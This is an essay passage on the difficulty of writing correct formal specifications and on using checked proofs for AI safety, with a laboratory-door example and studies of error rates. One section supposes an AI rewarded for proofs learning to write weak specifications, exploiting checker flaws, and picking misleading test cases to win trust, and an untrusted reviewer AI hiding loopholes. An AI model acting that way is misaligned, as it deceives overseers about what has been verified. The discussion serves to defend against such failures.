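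Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not detectably affect their accuracy.

They also tended to approve rules. Most answers were right when a rule guaranteed a win and wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and then stopped. The thirteen participants familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

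Hurley and colleagues tried to improve on this with 55 people and a similar game. Some participants had to draw routes before answering. To approve the rule, they had to draw three winning routes that obeyed it, and to reject it, one losing route. Some of these participants also had software that told them whether each route obeyed the rule. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would get 50%. The people who drew no routes got 62% right, and the two groups that drew them got 66% and 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Drawing routes also took about twice as long, and without the software's feedback, a third of the routes broke the rule.

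One participant had a different method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose job is to find loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

Most of these participants were members of the public in a single session, so specialists might do much better. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied people with training. The work followed a talk, attended by two of the researchers, whose introduction to linear temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This logic describes sequences of moments with four main words: always, eventually, next and until. The researchers asked people to translate formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad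 and colleagues) later put similar questions to other groups, including some questions about a version of the logic for sequences that end.

| Group | Formulas described wrongly | Formulas written wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 students who had read a textbook chapter but had no lecture | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |
| 57 students, after four lectures and practical work | 23% | 47% |
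| 11 students on a later run of that course, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 40 students on a specialist course, after lectures and homework | 16% | 21% to 25% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 24 people from a research symposium on the logic | 20% | 34% |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences mean little. Training seems to help, but even specialists got about a third of their formulas wrong. One researcher had to write a formula for a red light being on at exactly one moment. The formula required the light to be on at some moment and off forever after, which also allowed it to flash on and off any number of times before that. Four of the researchers' formulas had mistakes of this kind.

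The questions were designed to expose misunderstandings, and people had to answer most of them without software, so error rates in real work may be lower. But if an expert misreads one formula in five, and the errors are independent, the chance of reading ten formulas correctly is only about 11%.

Familiar words can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues describe studies in which Rick Vinter tested computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. When a specification mentioned real-world things, they reasoned from what they knew about those things instead of from the formula. Someone who reads the word "harm" in a safety specification may likewise assume its ordinary meaning without checking the definition.

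### A rule about a cancelled badge

In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". Suppose a laboratory wants this rule for its door: "Once staff cancel a badge, the door never opens for it again." For a given badge, let "cancel" be true at the moment staff cancel it, and "open" be true whenever the door opens for it. Here are three attempts at a formula:

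- **First-moment rule:** if cancel, then always not open.
- **Same-moment rule:** always (if cancel, then not open).
- **Permanent rule:** always (if cancel, then always not open).

A formula without "always" in front applies only to the first moment of the sequence. The first-moment rule therefore has an effect only if staff cancel the badge at the instant the system starts. The same-moment rule keeps the door shut only at the instant of cancellation. Both look much like the English sentence, but they allow different things:

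| What happens | Should the rule allow it? | First-moment rule | Same-moment rule | Permanent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The badge opens the door, and later staff cancel it | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Staff cancel the badge as the system starts, and it opens the door the next day | No | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| Staff cancel the badge after a week, and it opens the door the next day | No | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
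| After a week, the door opens for the badge at the instant staff cancel it | Unclear | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |

The permanent rule matches the sentence, but it still has two faults. A door that never opens for anyone satisfies it. The rule also doesn't cover a colleague who holds the door for someone with a cancelled badge.

### Finding the mistakes

Some tools simulate a specification by running it as if it were a program, which engineers call animation. ProB does this for specifications in a language called B. The user triggers "cancel" and checks whether "open" is still available. This exposes the same-moment rule immediately. It also exposes the first-moment rule, unless the user cancels the badge as the first step, which is a natural thing to do. Simulation doesn't expose the door that never opens, because the user sees that "open" is available before a cancellation and may not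 realise that the rule permits the door to open without requiring it.

**Generated examples.** A user can have a tool such as Alloy search for a sequence that obeys the rule but in which the badge is cancelled and later opens the door, instead of having to think of one. Two true-or-false facts over three moments give 4³ = 64 sequences, and the tool can search them all. Ten moments give about a million. The search misses faults that show up only in sequences longer than those searched, and somebody has to notice that an example is wrong.

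*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using a tool of this kind to write formulas for dangerous driving situations from an international standard. The researchers wrote a formula, looked at examples, found a gap between the formula and what they had meant, and revised the formula. They found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic, but nobody compared their results with those of people working without it. Hurley and colleagues found no clear benefit when people had to produce examples themselves, but examples that a computer picks to expose loopholes might work better.

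**Known cases.** The table above could serve as a set of tests. Cases that the rule should forbid can show that it is too weak, and cases that it should allow can show that it is too strict. For example, a rule that the door must never open passes every test in the "no" rows but fails the first row. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) adapted this kind of testing from ordinary software to specifications in *IronSpec*. They argue that nobody can prove a specification correct, and that careful reading was previously the only way to find its mistakes. They combine automatic sanity checks with a method for writing tests.

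A computer can also generate the cases at random and in large numbers, which programmers call property-based testing. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that this method flagged around 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. Bursuc and colleagues had found a similar share, roughly 9%, in a small sample. People who write benchmarks have good reason to get the specifications right, so other specifications may well be worse.

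**Vacuity checks** look for specifications that hold for a trivial reason. If the laboratory's system always starts with no cancelled badges, the condition in the first-moment rule is never true, and the check will report this. The same-moment rule passes the check because staff do cancel badges. Greenman and colleagues warn that a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

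Engineers can test a specification by mutation, which means damaging the program on purpose and checking whether the proof still works. If they delete the line that looks up cancelled badges, the proof of the first-moment rule still works, so that rule never required the line. The same-moment rule is also faulty, but this deletion doesn't reveal the fault. The proof of that rule fails, because the damaged door could open at the instant of cancellation. The engineers would find the fault if they instead made the program forget each cancellation a second later, because the proof would still work. The method therefore depends on choosing the right damage.

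Engineers can also check a formula by altering it. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching tool that creates wrong answers by changing a formula to match typical misunderstandings. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of its questions and got 23% of them wrong, most often because of a missing "always". A reviewer could use the same alterations. For example, dropping one "always" from the permanent rule gives one of the faulty rules. A computer can then find a sequence that one rule allows and the other forbids, and the reviewer can decide whether it should be allowed.

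People can test a rule by trying to prove statements that should follow from it if it is right. For example, if staff cancel a badge, it shouldn't open the door three moments later. This follows from the permanent rule but not from the other two, so trying to prove it exposes the faults in those two. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) recommends the same for definitions. It cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a difficult modern theorem in Lean and included theorems that make clear what each definition means. An AI can write the proofs, so people need to read only the statements.

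A contradictory specification passes every test of this kind, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the laboratory adds a rule that every badge it has ever issued must always open the door. No program can obey both rules after a cancellation. People should therefore also ask for a proof that the rules allow some acceptable sequence of events, such as one in which a badge opens the door and staff later cancel it.

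**Independent rewriting.** Two people can write the formula separately and let a computer compare the results. For linear temporal logic, an algorithm can always decide whether two formulas are equivalent. No such algorithm exists for the much richer logic of Lean, so a person or an AI has to look for a proof that the two statements are equivalent. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that both authors make, which is a real risk when a mistake is as common as the missing "always".

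None of the methods so far can find the colleague who holds the door, because "cancel" and "open" are the only facts in the formula. An expert reviewer who has worked in laboratory security would probably ask about it. They might also ask about an employee who leaves and comes back, since the permanent rule means the old badge can never work again, which may or may not be what the laboratory wants. The reviewer might misread the formula, so it makes sense to show them examples of what it allows as well.

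### AI that writes the specification

People make more mistakes when they write formulas than when they read them, which is a reason to let an AI do the writing. Having an AI translate ordinary language into a formal statement is called autoformalisation. It goes wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. If a formal version of Fermat's last theorem doesn't require the numbers to be positive, it is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI asked to prove or disprove that version could refute it in one line, and a sound checker would accept the refutation. A formal language's conventions can also cause trouble. Lean's basic type of whole numbers has no negative numbers, and it defines 3 − 5 as 0.

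*LogicSkills* (2026) found that leading language models were good at judging whether an argument is valid, but much weaker at translating sentences into logical symbols and at building countermodels (situations where an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false). An AI would need these two weaker skills to draft a specification and find its loopholes. Newer models may do better, and a search tool like Alloy can look for countermodels without a language model.

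A model may also quietly replace the problem with an easier one. In a mailing-list post, *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (2026), software engineering researcher Derek Jones calls this a particularly insidious bug. He prefers models that display their reasoning because he can then see how they interpreted his question, which wasn't always how he meant it.

For large AI-made proofs, Rute proposes that somebody extract the main theorem and every definition it depends on into a short template, with the proofs left blank, for a person to read. Tools such as SafeVerify then check the full proof against the template. In 2025 an AI system called Gauss proved a strong form of the prime number theorem in Lean, and the statement needed only one definition that wasn't already in Mathlib. Mathematicians have known the theorem for about a century, so a mistake in the formal version wouldn't make anyone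 doubt it. Tyler Josephson, whose group was preparing to formalise scientific results, replied that his field would be harder because it would need many definitions of its own and its literature is much less precise than that of mathematics.

In *Asking the Right Question* (2026), the computer scientist Brando Miranda argues that checking whether a formal statement matches an informal one takes far less work than checking a proof. He concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. His comparison is clearly right for a theorem like Fermat's, but the formula for the laboratory door is a single line, and it still took several methods to find out what it allows.

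### Translating back, and asking about cases

An AI can also translate a formula back into English for people to check. Exact translations can be hard to read. The tutor's automatic translator produced "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which its designers admit is confusing. A language model would write better English, but its translation might accidentally correct a mistake in the formula. If the first-moment rule contains the words "cancel" and "open", the model may report that cancelled badges never open the door, because that is the obvious intention. The risk is greater if the same model wrote the formula and still has the request in its context. It is safer to give the formula to a different model and replace the names with meaningless letters, so that the model can't infer the intention from them.

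People could avoid formulas altogether. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the person only labels example sequences and answers questions in plain language, and the software works out the formula. For the laboratory door, one question would be enough to choose among the three candidates. If staff cancel a badge after a week, may it open the door the next day? Answering "no" would leave only the permanent rule.

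A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so 20 answers can pick out one formula from about a million. The right formula has to be among the candidates, though, and the door that never opens would satisfy all three of these. People also have to label every case correctly, which should be easier than reading formulas because they only have to know what they want.

### When the same AI writes the specification and the proof

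Weak specifications are easier to prove, so they will be over-represented among specifications that come with a proof. Suppose an AI drafts 100 versions of a difficult theorem, and 10 are too weak by accident. If it can prove every weak version but only 10% of the correct ones, it will prove 10 weak versions and 9 correct ones. More than half of the proved statements are then too weak, even though the AI didn't intend to mislead anyone. If it can prove only 1% of the correct versions, weak ones make up about 92% of its successes. When the same source supplies both the specification and the proof, people should be more suspicious the harder the theorem is.

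Training can make this worse, because an AI that is rewarded for each accepted proof is also rewarded for proving weak statements, and may learn to write such statements. The same incentive leads models to exploit flaws in a checker, but here repairing the checker can't help because the proofs are valid.

An AI that wanted to mislead people could also influence how they test the specification. Suppose it offers the laboratory the first-moment rule, which does almost nothing, along with two test cases: the badge that opens the door before staff cancel it, and the badge that staff cancel as the system starts. The rule gives the right answer for both, so the staff confirm the cases and become more confident in the rule.

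Several precautions would help. People can settle the specification before anyone looks for a proof, as the guaranteed safe AI proposal requires, so that the difficulty of the proof can't influence the wording. They can write the final statement themselves, so that any mistakes in it are at least accidental. They can take the test cases from an exhaustive search instead of from the AI that wrote the rule. They can also have a second AI look for loopholes and reward it for each one it finds. But the two models may share blind spots if they learned from similar data, and an untrusted second AI might not report a loophole it finds.

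### Properties without agreed test cases

Nearly all these methods end with someone judging whether the specification treats a case correctly. The head of security can make that judgment for a door, but experts may disagree about harm, as they do about whether treatment 1 harms anyone in the earlier disease example. A reviewer can't use that case as a test until people agree on the answer, and generating more cases like it would only produce more disagreement.

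Clear cases can still rule out bad definitions. Most people would reject a rule against mass death that allows an AI to sterilise everyone, and that was enough to eliminate one of the six wordings. Mutation would have caught the fault in Nayebi's definition of a working off switch, because the theorem still holds when someone disconnects the switch in the model. Researchers could collect clear cases of deception, manipulation and resistance to shutdown, and test every proposed definition on them. This would take fairly little effort, and they could do it without settling the difficult cases first.

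A definition that passes such a collection may still have loopholes. Three moments at the laboratory door allow only 64 sequences, so a computer can check them all for loopholes. But nobody can list everything a powerful AI might do, and the labelled cases include only tricks that somebody had thought of.

Some cases will also be hard to label even when people can see them in full. Suppose a search tool finds that a specification allows an AI to reorganise a country's food supply over ten years, through thousands of contracts that each look reasonable. Even with every contract available, a reviewer would still have to work out whether together they leave people better fed or unable to eat without the AI's cooperation.

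## Does a checked proof remove the need to understand, or move it?

A reviewer who can't judge ten years of food contracts gets little help from a proof that they satisfy a specification, because the hard part is deciding whether the specification should have allowed them. Critics of formal verification conclude that a proof only moves the need for understanding from the AI's work to the specification.

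In a theorem, a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, and the proof is the chain of steps between them. Once a reliable checker has accepted the proof, people can skip reading it. They still have to understand the conclusion, the assumptions and the definitions, which make up Pollack's reading list, and judge whether the assumptions are true in their own case. Miranda, who favours relying on such proofs, gives nearly the same list. He writes that readers need to hold only "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions" in their heads, which he calls a much smaller object than the proof.

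Supporters and critics largely agree on what people would still have to understand if they had a checked proof. Whether that is less than they would have to understand without one depends on the theorem.

### When the move is a gain

| Claim | What people still have to understand | What they can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's last theorem | One line about whole numbers | 13 million lines of Lean |
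| Nobody can colour the numbers 1 to 7,825 red and blue without creating a one-coloured Pythagorean triple | That sentence | A 200-terabyte certificate |
| A payroll program pays railway staff correctly | More than 3,000 pay rates | The program and the proof that it follows the rates |
| An AI's method keeps a more capable successor under control | A definition of control and a model of the successor and its overseers | A million-line method and its proof |

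A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. A computer search in 2016 showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that checking the proof certificate still takes about two days on a computing cluster. The claim itself is simple, so relying on the checked certificate greatly reduces what a person has to understand.

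*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) gives the example of a payroll program for the French national railway, which had one rate for working uphill, another for working downhill, and so on. A specification has to list all the rates, and much of the program is the same list. Even with a proof that the two match, people still have to compare the list with what the railway had agreed to pay. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, wrote in a letter published in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) that a verifier could show only that "one encoding of a specification accomplished the same function as another".

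Comparing two encodings is still useful if different people wrote them. Suppose two clerks each copy out 3,000 rates and get one in a thousand wrong. Each list will contain about three mistakes, but the proof fails wherever the lists differ, and the chance that any rate is wrong in both lists is about 1 in 300. De Millo and colleagues point out that this benefit requires independence, which real projects lose as programmers revise the program and the specification in light of each other. If one AI misreads the pay agreement and then writes both lists, they will contain the same mistake and the proof won't catch it.

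People can also choose to prove a narrower property. "The program never pays anyone twice in the same month" takes one line to state, however many rates there are. Proving this is useful, but it doesn't check whether the rates are correct.

*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* argues that it sometimes helps to prove a theorem about more of the system. Suppose one program packs messages into a compact format and another unpacks them. If engineers verify the two programs separately, each specification has to define the format, and people have to read the definition. If engineers verify them together, they can prove that the message that comes out is the one that went in, and the format appears only inside the proof. This works because nobody using the programs cares about the format, and it stops working when somebody else's program has to read the packed messages.

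A statement's length is a poor guide to how much a reader must understand until someone has expanded its definitions. "The successor stays under control" is shorter than Fermat's last theorem, but its expanded version may run to thousands of lines about machines and people.

### Proofs as messages

De Millo and colleagues denied that formal proofs could give anyone confidence in a program, and described how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. By one estimate, mathematicians were publishing 200,000 theorems a year, of which only a tiny fraction were ever widely believed. Errors in published proofs could also go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

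In their account, other mathematicians correct such errors. Someone with a new proof tells a colleague, and the proof goes no further if the colleague is unconvinced. Later readers put the result in their own words, generalise it, and use it in other fields, and each successful use makes it more believable. Nobody would even read the proof of a program, because it would be long, dull and of no use for any other program.

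"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) wrongly predicted that a real program would never get the message "VERIFIED", as seL4 and CompCert show. It was right that few people would read such proofs, but this mattered less than it suggested, because a small program can check the steps. One letter in reply came from a self-described "classicist" who believed that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that its correctness is not a matter for "a general election".

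The dispute over the 1979 paper has continued. *A Polemical Overreach* (Lipton, 2019) reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a collection of 46 classics of computer science, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach". Omohundro goes further, saying that the paper set computer science back by decades and helped to leave the world with insecure software. His claim is hard to establish, because proofs took so much work that they would probably have been rare without the paper.

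Part of the 1979 argument survives, though, because people still come to trust definitions by using them. Mathematicians have built a large library on Lean's definitions of whole numbers and primes, and a serious mistake in one of them would probably have made some familiar theorem impossible to prove. A definition of harm that an AI writes for a single theorem has not been tested in this way. A switch with a cut wire satisfies Nayebi's definition of a working off switch, and other people tend to find mistakes of this sort when they try to use a definition. If checkers free people from reading proofs, that time would be well spent on the definitions.

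Another letter writer, Richard Hill, thought mistakes in specifications were the expensive ones. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff time maintaining and improving programs. Only 17% of that work was emergency fixes and debugging, while 40% was improvements users wanted. Some of those requests would have come from changing needs rather than mistakes in the specification, but proving the original programs correct would have saved none of that 40%.

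### The physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, because algorithms are abstract. But he argued that a program running on a computer is a physical cause of events, and people can learn about physical causes only from experience. He concluded that completely reliable verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

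The logician Jon Barwise sorted through the furious replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Three verification researchers, Bevier, Smith and Young, had answered that they were doing something like physical science, which aims at accurate prediction. They argued that if they modelled a computer down to its logic gates, the remaining gap between model and machine would be very small. Barwise thought both sides tended to confuse a thing with its mathematical model. A proof is about the model, and it applies to the thing to the extent that the model fits. The same is true of a theorem about a satellite's orbit. Models of computers fit better than most because engineers understand the machines they build.

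Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short refutation of Fetzer's claim that it is impossible to verify a program. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one running on a real machine, and the proof takes one step. This defeats the claim as Fetzer worded it, but only with a specification that places no requirements on the program. Fetzer still has defenders, such as the blogger egdaylight, who complains that researchers continue to speak of a program when they mean a mathematical model of one.

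Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the objection works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4 still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the system's speed, how it works with other software, and whether its functions do what people intended.

Barwise raised in passing a more serious difficulty for AI safety. A correct program may still be the wrong one for its surroundings. To rule that out, a proof needs a model of the program's users, including what they believe, what they want and what they can physically do. Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

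### What a correct proof leaves out

Even when the model fits, a proof may not explain anything. The 200-terabyte certificate shows that every colouring fails at 7,825, but it doesn't explain why the limit is there rather than at some other number. Yu and Jia suspect that AI systems will produce many proofs that nobody can shorten. At a thousand steps an hour, reading a billion-step proof would take about 500 years of full-time work. They propose requiring every large proof to come with versions that readers have time to check and that lose only a limited amount of meaning. They admit that there is no standard measure of lost meaning and that some proofs may have no such version.

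People often rely on things they can't explain. De Millo and colleagues give the example of Reverse Cuthill-McKee, an algorithm that rearranges large systems of equations so that computers can solve them faster. Because it had worked repeatedly in trials, programmers used it for years before anyone could show why it was better than its predecessor. A method for controlling an AI more capable than any before it would have no such record.

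The missing explanation also matters if developers change how they train the successor. The old theorem may no longer apply, and people who know only that it was true can't tell whether the change is important. The AI might produce a new proof in an hour, but they would depend on it for each new proof and would have to check each new set of assumptions themselves.

A proof also doesn't show what happens when its assumptions fail. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof. The programmer still wouldn't know how the program behaves outside its limits, but might feel safe enough to remove the precautions against failure. They called this the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a 1970s programming language, had already left out provisions for handling errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

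How much this matters depends on whether small violations of the assumptions have small effects. Barwise notes that if the world is "continuous enough", nearly true assumptions give nearly true conclusions. The earlier drone is an example. In a wind of 6.1 metres per second instead of 6, it could end up 3.4 metres from the wall instead of 3.5.

Software often behaves very differently after a small change in input. With the Lean runtime fault that lean-zip exposed, a file that claimed to hold 2⁶⁴ − 25 bytes only made a memory request fail, but a file that claimed one byte more could make the program overwrite other data. Paulson compares testing a computer to testing a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

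Nobody knows which of these a future AI would resemble. People can ask for a stronger theorem that puts a stated limit on how much the guarantee weakens if an assumption is slightly wrong. Nayebi's limit on how often an AI will misbehave, given the error in its learned scores, is a theorem of this kind. Each such addition gives people more to read.

### A gigabyte from an alien

In *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*, Quinn Dougherty, who had worked with proof assistants for four years, imagines an alien sending a one-gigabyte Coq file containing a purported proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The file passes the check, but Dougherty says that this doesn't oblige anyone to believe the hypothesis. He treats a proof that people don't understand as evidence to weigh against everything else they know. He also advises against asking a language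 model to summarise it.

A commenter asked what could go wrong once people had checked that the file really states the Riemann hypothesis, since the chance that a transistor fails during the check is tiny. Dougherty agreed about the transistor and thought a bug in Coq or a mistake in the formal statement more likely. But he said he was mainly concerned with the process by which mathematicians come to understand an argument, which he regards as central to mathematics.

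A friend of Dougherty's suggested cutting the file into 1,000-line pieces and sending them to a thousand experts. Dougherty guessed that this would give two or three times as much assurance as trusting the software alone. It would be an odd use of the experts, since the kernel already checks steps better than they do. They might notice a strange definition, but a few of them could do that by reading the statement and everything it depends on.

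Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem is a milder version of the example, because mathematicians already had a proof they believed. Nobody had to read the Lean proof's 13 million lines, since its statement matched Mathlib's and an independent checker accepted it.

Dougherty is right that a checked proof is evidence, but that evidence can be very strong. Suppose people give a new alignment method a 1% chance of being safe, and a false claim of safety is a thousand times less likely than a true one to pass the checker. Once the proof passes, the chance rises to about 91%, even if nobody understands the proof. If a false claim is a million times less likely to pass, the chance rises to 99.99%.

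The calculation assumes that the formal statement means what people think it means. If there is a one in five chance that it doesn't, a perfect proof leaves them only about 80% confident in what they meant to prove, however many checkers accept it. That chance is very small for the Riemann hypothesis, because many mathematicians know the statement well, but it could easily be larger than one in five for a new definition of safety.

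### Present positions

People who work on AI safety and formal methods would treat a million-line method for controlling a successor in quite different ways.

Tegmark and Omohundro would refuse to run an AI-made solution without a proof. They distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have good reason to be confident that it is, and they think only proof can provide that confidence. Omohundro has since said that critics read the argument backwards. He claims that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, not that a proof makes safety easy. This is a good reply to the objection that proof isn't enough, but it doesn't help people decide whether a particular proof is about the right thing. Tegmark and Omohundro also imagine a hierarchy of machine-enforced rules, with basic human values perhaps written into the highest. Much of what people have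 to understand would then be in that one rule, which nobody has written.

Dougherty calls formal verification for alignment "the trick that never works". He has tried to solve alignment four or five times, for at least a couple of months each time. He thinks the specification is hard to write, and he also expects companies that care about proofs to lose to companies that care about users, so a proved method might never reach the AI that matters. But he agreed with a developer of self-driving car software who suggested proving modest facts about the code around a model, such as that the code doesn't leak memory and always finishes on time. Other specialists in formal methods similarly treat proof as one layer of defence. They would use it on the software that confines the successor, and would expect an attacker to look for a way round the proved part.

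Hatfield-Dodds' two main objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated* are that networks are too large to reason about and that the world is too complicated to model. Neither applies to a closed system such as an encryption library, where proofs have done well. His testing tool, Hypothesis, does not require a full specification. A programmer writes one property the program should have, and the tool looks for inputs that break it. This takes much less understanding than writing a full specification, but it gives no guarantee.

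Miranda would have machines check the proof and people check the formal statement of what it proves. He thinks this will become more urgent as AI systems produce arguments that experts can't follow, and cites OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that a model had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. His colleagues worry about students who feel sure of a result but can't explain it. Miranda accepts that this danger remains, because a person who skims the formal statement is no better off than one who skims the proof.

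His division of labour already works well for mathematics. To extend it to AI safety, people must be able to write what they want as a formal question. Miranda is optimistic about this and sees no reason in principle why feelings, values and even love couldn't be described formally in a rich enough language, though he doesn't offer such a description.
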